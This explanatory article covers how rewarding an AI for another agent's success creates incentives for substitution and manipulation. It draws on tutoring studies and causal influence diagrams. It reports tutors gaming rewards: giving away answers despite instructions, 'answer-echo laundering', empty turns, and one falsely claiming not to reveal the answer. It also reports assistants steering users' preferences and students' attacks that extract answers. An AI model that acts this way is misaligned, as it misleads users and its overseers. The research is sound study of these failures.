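# Rewarding an AI for another agent's success and the incentive to steer that agent

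## How paying a helper for someone else's success can go wrong

Developers usually train an AI system by scoring its own output, for example by checking whether an answer is right or a program runs. For some systems, they instead score how another agent does. A tutoring model earns reward when a student solves the next problem, an assistant when its user reaches a goal, and a household robot when the person it serves gains more control over events. Here, the *helper* is the AI whose reward depends on how another agent does, and the *helped party* is the human or AI whose success, choices or control the reward measures.

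A reward for another agent's success roughly measures what people want from a teacher or an assistant, but that success can rise for reasons other than help. Instead of helping, the helper may find it easier to do the task itself, which is *substitution*, or to change the other agent's goals, beliefs or choices because doing so raises the helper's own reward, which is *steering*.

The helper is trained through reinforcement learning. It starts with a *policy*, a rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and the training procedure changes the policy to make actions that earned higher rewards more likely. Because the procedure uses only the number, a success that came from good teaching counts the same as one that came from the helper supplying the answer.

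Imitation learning instead trains a system on the discrepancy between its behaviour and an expert's demonstrations, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. A tutor that learns by copying transcripts of good human tutors isn't rewarded when its student passes, and it will give away answers about as often as the humans in the transcripts did. However, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that human data contains manipulative behaviour, which language models seem to learn. This fault comes from the examples, and better examples would remove it. When a system is rewarded for its own task result, substitution can't arise, because the system is supposed to do the task itself.

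### Four actions and three rewards

In an invented example, a person wants to write a computer program that meets a demanding specification. They succeed with probability 0.4 on their own, 0.7 if the helper coaches them, and 0.95 if the helper writes the program. The helper can also persuade the person to want a simpler program. They then succeed with probability 0.9 by the new goal and 0 by the old one, because nobody is trying to write the original program any more.

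A developer could score this helper in at least three ways: by whether the goal the person has at the end is met, whether their original goal is met, or whether they can afterwards meet their original goal without help.

| Helper's action | Final goal met | Original goal met | Person can meet original goal unaided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coach | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
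| Do the task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Talk the person into an easier goal | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two entries in the last column rest on assumptions. The 0.7 for coaching holds only if the person retains what they learned. The 0 for the easier goal holds only if a person who has dropped the original goal won't attempt it later. If an examiner made them attempt it anyway, that entry would be 0.4, and coaching would still come first in the column.

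The final-goal reward ranks two shortcuts, doing the task for the person and then talking them down to an easier goal, above coaching, and ranks leaving them alone last. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with the same structure. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about health earned more reward than encouraging her to keep up good habits. So it soothes her and supports her eating fast food, and she ends up truly satisfied. The paper concludes that scoring by the person's final preferences gives the AI almost unlimited freedom to influence them, because their initial evaluations no longer count.

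Scoring by the original goal moves the easier goal from second place to last, but it leaves substitution in first place at 0.95, ahead of coaching at 0.7.

Coaching scores highest only under the unaided-afterwards reward. But under that reward, doing the task scores 0.4, the same as doing nothing, which is wrong for many tasks. Someone who wants a tax return filed by Friday usually doesn't want to learn to file it alone, so the reward suits a tutor much better than an accountant. It is also harder to measure, since the developer has to wait and then watch an unaided attempt. Researchers have proposed a broader, related reward for the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can affect later states of the world.

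### Why subtracting a baseline does not help

The obvious fix of crediting the helper only with the difference it makes leaves its actions ranked in the same order. Under this fix, the developer compares the actual outcome with a *baseline*, which is the outcome without the helper's contribution or under a default action. Here the baseline is 0.4, because the person would have succeeded 0.4 of the time anyway. Subtracting it changes the final-goal rewards to 0 for leaving the person alone, 0.3 for coaching, 0.55 for doing the task and 0.5 for talking them down. The order stays the same in this column and the other two because the same number is subtracted from every entry in a column.

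Developers do subtract baselines in reinforcement learning, but for a different purpose. Training estimates how to adjust the policy from a limited number of tries, so the estimates are noisy. Subtracting a baseline recentres the rewards around the expected reward, which can reduce the noise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this leaves the average adjustment unchanged provided the baseline does not depend on the action taken. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the derivation. Write π(a) for the probability of action a, Q(a) for its expected reward and b for the baseline. The average adjustment is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) of the sum of π(a) × (Q(a) − b) over all actions. The baseline contributes −b times the total of the probabilities. Since the probabilities always total 1, this contribution is constant and its gradient is zero.

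An action can earn positive credit and still become less likely during training if other actions earn more. In the example, suppose the helper starts out choosing each of the four actions a quarter of the time, using a common kind of policy that keeps one adjustable score per action and turns the scores into probabilities. Its average final-goal reward is 0.7375. Coaching earns only 0.7, so on average the first update makes coaching less likely, with or without the baseline, even though coaching adds 0.3 to the person's chances.

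A baseline can change the ranking, possibly for the worse, if it depends on what the helper does. Suppose the developer re-measures the person's unaided success rate every month and subtracts the latest figure. If the helper did every task for a year, that rate might fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the credit for doing the next task would rise from 0.55 to 0.85. If the helper coached the person well for a year instead, the rate might rise to 0.7, and the scheme would then penalize the helper's good teaching by giving it no credit when the person succeeded at that rate.

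### Tracing the paths from action to reward

The example has four actions and known numbers, but nobody has such a table for a real system. Causal influence diagrams need less information. An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem, which analysts long used to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses these diagrams to predict what a system will do once training has optimised it for an objective.

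A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node represents what the agent chooses, a utility node represents what its training maximises, and the remaining nodes represent everything else that matters in the situation. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Any other arrow means that the first node can causally affect the second. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a machine learning system that recommends a calorie intake and whose utility is the user's fitness. Fitness is affected by both the recommendation and the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe and has to guess from a step count.

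An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable X if influencing X is a way to change its own reward. The exact definition compares two cases. In the first, the agent follows an optimal policy. In the second, X takes the value it would have had under some other action d, while the agent's actual choice still affects everything else as before. The incentive exists if the expected reward differs between the two cases for every optimal policy. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes the same thing as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in all other ways. The incentive exists if the choice made with the X-only copy matters to the reward.

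The graphical test for a control incentive over X is much simpler than the definition. The incentive exists if a path that follows the arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and whose utility is the students' test performance. Going online affects attendance, and attendance affects test performance, so the lecturer has a control incentive over attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no control incentive over illness.

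In the programming example, suppose the helper can't write the program itself, which leaves three actions. Under the final-goal reward, the best one is persuading the person to choose an easier goal, which has an expected reward of 0.9. Now suppose the helper takes the same action, but the person keeps the goal they would have had if the helper had left them alone. The person works on the original program without coaching and succeeds with probability 0.4. Changing only the goal lowers the expected reward from 0.9 to 0.4, so the helper has an instrumental control incentive over the person's goal.

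The original-goal reward doesn't remove this incentive. Coaching is now the best action, with a reward of 0.7. If the helper coached but the person's goal took the value it would have had if the helper had talked them down, the reward would fall to 0. The action therefore still affects the reward through the person's goal, but the helper now gains by keeping the person on the original goal, including when they have good reason to abandon it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences that a user, Charlie, has at the outset. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot can be expected to encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them.

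### Which paths to cut

The helper can raise its reward by coaching the person, which improves their skill and then their own attempt. It can also talk them into an easier goal, or write the program itself without their involvement. If a designer tried to make the helper safe by removing every path to reward that runs through the person, only the last option would remain. Credit for another agent's success normally depends on that agent's choices, and it has to if the helper is to teach or advise at all. So a control incentive over something about the person isn't objectionable in itself, and the designer has to decide which paths to remove.

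Cutting a path mostly means changing what the reward depends on, since the designer can rarely stop a helper's actions from affecting people. The unaided-afterwards reward does this because a program the helper wrote no longer affects the reward, while the person's skill still does. Everitt, Carey and colleagues give the example of a content recommendation system that is rewarded for clicks. It has an incentive to influence users' opinions because an emotional user, for example, may be easier to predict. If the reward is instead the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, discusses path-specific objectives, which cut the path within the objective itself by ignoring gains that come through the user's preferences.

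A designer can also limit an agent's incentives to the current step. *MONA* (2025) applies the graphical test to a training method that optimises each step of a long task separately and relies on approval to account for later effects. When such an agent picks an action, it has a control incentive over the state and rewards of that step only, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent also has one over those of later steps. This would discourage a tutor from slow manipulation, which needs many steps, but most teaching needs many steps too, so the approval would have to account for its benefit.

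Cutting a path can also fail without the designer noticing. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. In the programming example, a designer might cut the path through the person's stated goal but leave one through their confidence. If the helper gained by lowering that confidence, it could still lead the person to settle for the simpler program.

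### What the diagram can rule out

A diagram can establish that an instrumental goal is absent but never that it is present, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) state in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. If no path runs from the decision through X to the utility, no choice of numbers produces an instrumental control incentive over X. If a path exists, some choice of numbers produces one, but the real numbers may be different. An arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. If the person in the example is too stubborn for any argument to move, the arrow from the helper's action to their goal is harmless.

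The diagram also doesn't rank incentives by strength. The entries 0.7 and 0.95 look the same on it, even though the difference between them makes substitution the highest-scoring option.

A finding of no control incentive also depends on the diagram having the right arrows. In the calorie example's diagram, the recommendation has no effect on how much the user exercises, so the test finds no control incentive over exercise. But people who eat less may well move less, and adding an arrow for that effect makes the incentive possible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known, but reply that many of them follow directly from how designers build the agent and its objective. That is fair for the reward, but less reassuring for the parts of the diagram that describe human behavior, which designers don't specify.

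The basic test for a control incentive examines one decision and holds everyone else's policy fixed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that when other agents adapt, a system can behave as if it had a control incentive that this test does not find. Their example is a common training design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to score them. The actor's objective is the critic's score, but the actor ends up acting as if to control the environment, because the critic learns to predict real reward. Students and users also adapt. A student who has learned that the tutor will eventually finish the problem may wait for it to do so, and a diagram of a single exchange would not show this.

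Even if the training set-up creates an incentive to steer the other agent, the system may not act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list possible reasons: limited data, too little training, low capacity, or training that settles on a policy that is adequate but not optimal.

### Teaching, advice and manipulation

If a helper is often meant to influence the party it helps, we need a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI systems using four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They discuss difficulties with each feature and don't offer a finished definition.

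A system has an *incentive* to behave in a certain way if that behaviour raises its reward in training. An incentive to influence someone doesn't by itself make the influence harmful. For example, a reinforcement learning system that decides the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change students' beliefs for the better, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

The *intent* criterion is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. A system has intent in this sense if its behaviour can be understood as part of a reasoning or planning process about how that behaviour affects some objective. This does not imply consciousness or moral status. Researchers disagree about how to measure intent, but Kenton and colleagues propose something close to a usable experiment, which is to check whether the system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world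 differently. One could retrain the programming helper with simulated people whose goals never change. If the talking-down disappears, its effect on people's goals was what sustained it.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is mainly what distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while one who knows but does not assent is being coerced. If the helper says openly that the specification is too ambitious for the time available, gives its reasons, and the person agrees, that is advice, and may be good advice. If it refuses to help with anything except the simpler program, it moves toward coercion. If it quietly exaggerates every difficulty until the person is discouraged, that is manipulation. True statements can also manipulate,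 as when someone mentions recent crashes to keep a traveller off a plane. Covertness is hard to measure because users may be mistaken about how a system works, and asking them whether it changed their minds can itself prompt a yes.

*Harm* is the feature most entangled with value judgements. One definition they cite counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it. When the person is talked into the easier goal, their chance of achieving the original goal falls from 0.4 to zero. By the goal they now hold, they are doing very well, and they may say so sincerely. The table doesn't show which goal should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues considered a cautious rule that avoids this choice by allowing a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to hold. Talking the person into the easier goal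 fails this test because inaction would have left them a 0.4 chance of achieving the original one. But if the possible preferences disagree enough, inaction may be the only policy that passes. They compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change, including this one, and found that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

The final-goal reward captures none of this except the incentive. It gives the same 0.9 whether the person changed their mind after an honest conversation or after a discouraging campaign they never noticed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user. It cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that agents with hidden incentives can measurably shift users' beliefs over the short term in everyday advice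 conversations, and it uses belief shift as its own measure of influence. A good maths lesson would also shift beliefs, so an experimenter who uses this measure needs separate evidence that the objective was hidden.

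## Tutors rewarded for their students' correct answers

A tutor rewarded when its student answers correctly can often raise its reward fastest by supplying the answer. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. They trained a small language model, which later papers call TutorRL, to tutor a simulated student in mathematics, and varied the penalty for giving away solutions, starting from zero.

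### Testing the student on the tutored problem

The student was another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its weights never changed, so the tutor could affect its answers only through the text of the conversation. The researchers picked problems that this model solves between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. In about half of the dialogues the student opened with an attempt, and in the rest the tutor wrote first. The tutor's prompt instructed it never to reveal the answer. After at most 16 turns, the student wrote eight solutions to the same problem, with the whole conversation still in its context.

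The main part of the reward is the solve rate, the fraction of those eight solutions that are correct. A third language model then judged the dialogue under two sets of instructions, one about revealing too much and one about writing like a patient, concise teacher. It gave two verdicts under each, and a single rejection was enough to trigger a penalty, λ:

- reward = solve rate, if every verdict accepts the dialogue
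- reward = solve rate − λ, if any verdict rejects it

Whether the tutor earns more by telling or by coaching depends on the size of λ. Suppose the student succeeds 90% of the time if the tutor states the solution and 60% of the time after good coaching. With λ at 0, telling earns 0.9 and coaching earns 0.6. With λ at 0.5, telling earns 0.4 if the judge rejects the dialogue, so coaching earns more. On a harder problem, coaching might get the student to just 20%, and telling would again earn more, by 0.4 to 0.2. A λ of 1 or more prevents this whenever the judge rejects the dialogue, because a solve rate can't exceed 1 and the tutor then earns at most zero.

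Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the resulting tutors on 500 new problems, with a different model judging whether the tutor had given the solution away.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
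| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judge's verdicts only, no solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution three times as often as it had before training, although its prompt still forbade this. The student's success rate rose by 36.2 points, from roughly a quarter of such problems when working alone to about 60%. The tutor model solves 66% of them, so the student's rate is about as close to the tutor's as one would expect if the student mostly copied.

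A penalty of λ = 1.5 reduced the share of dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution to 5.4%. It also reduced the student's gain to 21.2 points, which is still nearly twice the gain before training. The result at λ = 0.5 is the most encouraging for the solve-rate reward, because that tutor gave away slightly fewer solutions than the untrained model, yet its student gained almost three times as much. Some of this gain may come from good teaching and some from giving away the solution in pieces, since the researchers also saw tutors with low penalties feed the student fragments of the answer, with questions like "2+3=?".

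The results don't change smoothly with λ. The tutor trained at λ = 1.25 beats the one trained at λ = 1.0 on both measures, which may be chance variation between training runs. The tutor trained at λ = 1.0 also gave away the solution in 18.4% of dialogues, even though doing so should no longer have increased its reward. The judge used in training was smaller than the one used for the final test, so it may have missed some of these cases, and the tutor benefits from giving away a solution when the judge doesn't detect it.

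The λ = 0.75 tutor taught a wrong answer in one of the dialogues that the paper prints as good guidance. In the problem, someone pressed the square-root key instead of the square key and got 9, and the task is to find what the square key would have shown. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor led its student to 81 and announced that this was the correct answer. It added that it wasn't giving the answer away, then praised the student for working it out alone. Neither set of judging instructions included checking the tutor's mathematics.

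### Making the next question easier

Another design rewards the tutor when the student's next reply is correct. A tutor can raise this reward without revealing any solution by asking an easier question. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible tutor messages for each point in a conversation. They scored each message by averaging the predicted chance that the student's next reply would be correct and a grade for teaching quality from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They then trained a small model to prefer the higher-scoring messages.

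The predicted chance that the student would reply correctly was 0.65 after the trained tutor's messages, 0.49 after GPT-4o's and 0.45 after human tutors'. According to Scarlatos and colleagues, the trained tutor scored higher mainly because it set concrete tasks that were more feasible for the student. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen and told the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 is. The predicted chance of a correct reply was 0.59 for GPT-4o's message and 0.84 for the trained tutor's.

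Breaking a problem into steps is ordinary good teaching, and the researchers argue that most of the tutor's tasks went beyond simple arithmetic. But the correctness score rises whether the step is well chosen or trivial, so only the teaching grade discourages trivial steps. That grade was 10 out of 10 for both strawberry messages. Two human annotators ranked the trained tutor's messages as the most likely to get a correct reply, although their rankings hardly agreed with each other. No real students took part, so nobody knows whether the easier questions led to more learning.

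### Testing the student on a new problem

How much to help a student is an old problem in education research, which Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the *assistance dilemma* in 2007. A student given too little help struggles, and one given too much learns nothing because the tutor did the work. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) argue that TutorRL's reward favours giving help, because it tests the student on the tutored problem with the tutor's words in view. The penalty then has to counteract the rest of the reward. Their training recipe, EDUARDO, changes the test so that telling the student the answer should no longer raise the score.

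Every tutored problem in EDUARDO has a partner problem that the student never discusses with the tutor. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the partners by changing the numbers or the story and keeping the method. If the tutored problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, its partner asks the same about 34,034, where the answer is 50, so remembering only "53" doesn't help the student solve it.

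Before any dialogue, the student, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with fixed weights, attempts the partner problem 16 times. This pre-test sets the baseline before the lesson starts, so the tutor can't lower it to make the later improvement look larger. Like any fixed baseline, it doesn't change which lesson on a given problem scores best.

The tutor and the student then discuss the original problem. When they finish, the training program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages unchanged. The student attempts the partner problem another 16 times with only this masked conversation to refer to. If it wrote down how to split a number into primes during the lesson, it can use that again, but it can no longer see an explanation that appeared only in the tutor's messages.

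The learning gain is the student's improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. If the student solved the partner problem 25% of the time before the lesson and 43% after it, the gain is 0.18 / 0.75, or 0.24. If the student got worse, the gain is the change in success rate, without the division. A positive gain also shrinks when the tutor's messages or private reasoning run too long.

Finally, the dialogue has to pass two gates, and a judge model votes three times on each. The dialogue fails the first if the tutor states something false, confirms a wrong step or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected. It fails the second for *handover*, where the tutor gives the student the solution or leaves only trivial work. Naming the key method before the student has tried anything counts as handover, even if the tutor phrases it as a question. For example, "What do you get when you factor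 out x?" fails if factoring out x was the key step. A dialogue that fails either gate receives a reward of −0.2, regardless of what the student learned.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had also tried replacing the whole reward with a fixed penalty. With their same-problem test, this kept solutions given away to 5.3%, but the student's gain fell to 12.6 points. Macina and colleagues expected less conflict because their gates don't have to outweigh a reward for giving away the solution. They used one setting for all their tutors, which ranged from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

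### Why the tutor went on telling

Macina and colleagues trained their smallest tutor once with the full recipe and three times with one part missing, to find out what each part does. The last column below comes from a separate test on conversations with human teachers and shows how often a scoring model preferred the tutor's reply to the teacher's.

| Training | Learning gain on new problem | Handover | Preferred to human teacher |
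|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The gain is nearly the same in every row, but handover ranges from 31% to 61% in the rows with usable figures. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen no reason to prefer one tutor to another. Macina and colleagues conclude that the student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether the student constructs the answer or copies it.

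With the new problem and the mask, handing over the solution is no longer the tutor's best option, but it can still score as well as teaching. The tutor holds 16 dialogues about the same problem, and training strengthens the behaviour in dialogues that score above the group's average and weakens the behaviour in those that score below it. Suppose the tutor hands over the solution in eight dialogues and teaches in the other eight, and every dialogue earns 0.24. All 16 are then at the average, so training doesn't discourage handing over the solution. If the handover gate catches those eight, they earn −0.2 and the average drops to 0.02. Training then weakens handing over the solution, which scores 0.22 below the average, and strengthens teaching, which scores 0.22 above it.

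Without that push, a tutor keeps its initial habits, and language models tend to start out answering questions. Qwen3-14B, one of the untrained models in the study, handed over the solution in 98% of dialogues. Training with the full recipe reduced this to 32%. The largest tutor handed over the solution in 9% of dialogues both before and after training, though the recipe still raised the student's gain.

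The mask also misses any of the tutor's words that the student copies into its own messages. During development, the researchers saw tutors tell the student the answer and ask it to repeat it, which they call answer-echo laundering. Their correctness gate now also rejects dialogues in which the tutor dictates what the student should write. Other tutors wrote turns with no content and were rewarded for gains the student made unaided.

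That second trick points to a weakness in the measure. Tutors that handed over the solution in 83% to 93% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, while every competent tutor produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29. Before training, the smallest model produced no visible message in 70% of its turns, and its student still gained 0.10. The student apparently improves considerably just by writing out its own attempts, which leaves little room for a better tutor to produce a larger gain. Macina and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a weak way to rank tutors and base their claims about teaching quality on outside tests. In those tests, removing any part of the recipe lowered the preference for the tutor over human teachers in the table's dataset. In a second dataset, however, the tutor without gates did slightly better than the full recipe, at 74.0% against 72.4%.

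The 13% for training without masking does not show that masking causes handover, because 27% of the tutor's turns in that run reached the student empty and so couldn't give anything away. The tutor's private reasoning had used up the space in those turns. In the same run, 40% of the dialogues broke off early. The other rows are better evidence, but each comes from a single training run of one small model, so another run might give different figures.

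Handover rates also depend heavily on the judge and on what counts as a handover. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which TutorRL was trained, gave away the solution in 29.3% of dialogues in the TutorRL paper and 93% in the EDUARDO paper. The EDUARDO paper used a different judge and a broader definition, which also counts leaving the student only trivial work. By that measure, TutorRL gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues. So TutorRL's rate of 5.4% at its highest penalty doesn't show that it withholds solutions more than the largest EDUARDO tutor, whose rate was 9%.

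### Teaching habits that a single problem doesn't reward

EDUARDO's reward doesn't specify any teaching technique, so changes in how often the tutor uses each technique show what the reward encourages. Macina and colleagues compared their largest tutor with the same model before training, in 100 situations taken from real tutoring sessions. Explaining fell from 18.5% of the tutor's moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, as expected from the gates. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Requests that the student justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although the gates don't require them. These requests get the student to write down its reasoning, which is all it can use in the masked test.

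The trained tutor stopped assigning independent work. Good tutors withdraw their help as the student improves, and the benefit appears over later problems. In EDUARDO, a lesson covers one problem and the test follows at once, so this benefit never reaches the reward. That would explain why training didn't encourage independent work, but not why it disappeared. Encouraging remarks don't raise the reward either, yet they stayed about as rare as before, at 2.0% of moves compared with 1.7% before training. Independent work probably disappeared because it uses up a turn in which a guiding question would have drawn out more reasoning. It would then earn less reward than the alternatives, whereas encouragement would barely reduce the reward.

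Lessons that ran over several problems and ended with a test could reward the tutor for withdrawing help. But they would take longer to run, and it would be harder to tell which of the tutor's many messages had affected the result. They would also suit a student that retains what it learns, whereas the simulated student has no memory beyond the conversation. Nor does it get bored, lose confidence or hold the misconceptions that children develop. Macina and colleagues warn that a tutor trained against a single simulated student may adapt to that student's particular failures.

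### A school experiment with an unaided exam

Real students have taken a test much like EDUARDO's, though with tutors that were not trained on a student's success. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes at a school in Turkey each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem resembled a practice problem, much as EDUARDO's partner problems resemble the tutored ones.

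The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and was prompted to help with the problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which was prompted to give hints and never the full solution. Its prompt also contained the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

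| Practice with | Practice score (0 to 1) | Exam score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.137 higher (48%) | 0.054 lower (17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.361 higher (127%) | 0.004 lower (no clear difference) |

If a developer had rewarded the tutors for practice scores, GPT Base would have received more reward than if its students had used no AI, even though they did worst on the exam. GPT Tutor would have received the most, though its students learned about as much as those with textbooks. With the usual margin of error, its estimated effect on exam scores was between about −0.03 and +0.02. The safeguards therefore prevented most of the harm, but there is no evidence from the experiment that they made students learn more.

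Students' opinions of how they had done would also have been a poor reward. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

Students seem to have copied GPT Base's answers, and the message they sent it most often was "What is the answer?" When asked for the answer to each practice problem ten times, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues found that its logical errors lowered practice scores but didn't clearly lower scores on the matching exam problems, as they might have if GPT Base had harmed students by misinforming them. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, even though students should have been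 able to spot them. A more accurate model would avoid these errors, but students could still copy its answers just as easily.

GPT Tutor withheld answers, but it also had the correct answers and the teachers' advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between the two tutors came from withholding alone. The exam also came straight after practice, so it didn't measure what students remembered weeks later.

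### Students who try to extract the answer

TutorRL and EDUARDO used simulated students whose prompts told them it was best to collaborate with the teacher. A tutor trained only with cooperative students gets little practice at refusing to give the answer, which many of the Turkish students simply asked for.

*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested tutors on 240 school-level word problems with simulated students who tried to get the answer. Each tutor's prompt contained the correct solution and an instruction not to reveal it. The students demanded the answer outright, claimed distress, offered a wrong answer in the hope of a correction, flattered the tutor, or invented reasons why revealing the answer would be good teaching. Invented reasons and other misleading context worked best, with an average success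 rate of 74% across tutors. Emotional pressure worked least well but still succeeded in 47% of dialogues.

TutorRL revealed the answer in 17% of dialogues when the attacker was a language model simply prompted to extract it. The rate was 75% with requests the researchers wrote by hand and 83% with a model they trained on examples of such attacks. The 17% rate is due more to a weak attacker than to a strong tutor, since in 66% of those dialogues the attacker followed the tutor's hints and solved the problem itself.

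The model TutorRL was built from scored 14%, 75% and 82% in the same three tests. Training against a cooperative student had therefore given TutorRL almost no protection, though it held out longer against the handwritten requests, for about eight turns instead of five or six. GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model with no special training as a tutor, withheld direct answers far more reliably, but some of its hints made the answer obvious.

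Zhao and colleagues also tried two defences that need no further training. One has the tutor write out a plan for guiding the student before each reply. The other has a second model check the reply for the answer and a third rewrite it if necessary. Against the trained attacker, a tutor based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model revealed the answer in 70% of dialogues with no defence, 3% with planning and 4% with checking. The 7-billion-parameter version benefited much less, with its rate falling from 82% to 38% with planning and 61% with checking. These tests measured only whether the tutor revealed the answer, not the quality of its hints, so a tutor that refused to help at all would have scored perfectly.

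## Language models trained to make other models succeed

When one model helps another with a task, writing the answer for it can be good help, because it often doesn't matter whether the other model learns anything. A tutor that did the same for a student would have failed, because the student was supposed to learn. The helping model can still lead the other model to a worse result, or to one that only looks good by the measure the developer chose.

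### Team rewards and difference rewards

The simplest way to make one agent's reward depend on the others is a *team reward*, which gives every agent the same score for what they achieve together. This gives each agent a reason to help, but the score is a noisy measure of what any one agent contributed. If a hundred agents act at once and the team does well, training makes all hundred actions more likely, including the ones that did harm.

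Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the *difference reward*, which is the team's result minus what it would have been without the agent. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls it the "wonderful life" reward and explains that the subtraction removes some of the noise from other agents' activity. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compares it with a team reward, which gives every agent the team's full result. In the test problem, many agents each choose a night to visit a bar, and the team's result depends on how many come each night. Both rewards led to the best possible attendance, but the team reward took longer. When only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, 5 times as long as the difference reward. When every night counted equally, it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long.

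The result without the agent is a fixed baseline, so subtracting it speeds up learning without changing which actions are best. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) states that a change in an agent's behaviour affects its difference reward exactly as much as it affects the team's result, including when the change works through a teammate. If talking a teammate out of its plan raises the team's result by 0.2, the agent gains 0.2 whether it is rewarded with the team's result or the difference reward.

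This holds only if "without the agent" means without its influence on the others too, so Wolpert and Tumer's full definition also resets everything the agent affected. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler version that replaces one agent's action and holds the others' behaviour fixed. That version can reward an agent for making its teammates dependent on it.

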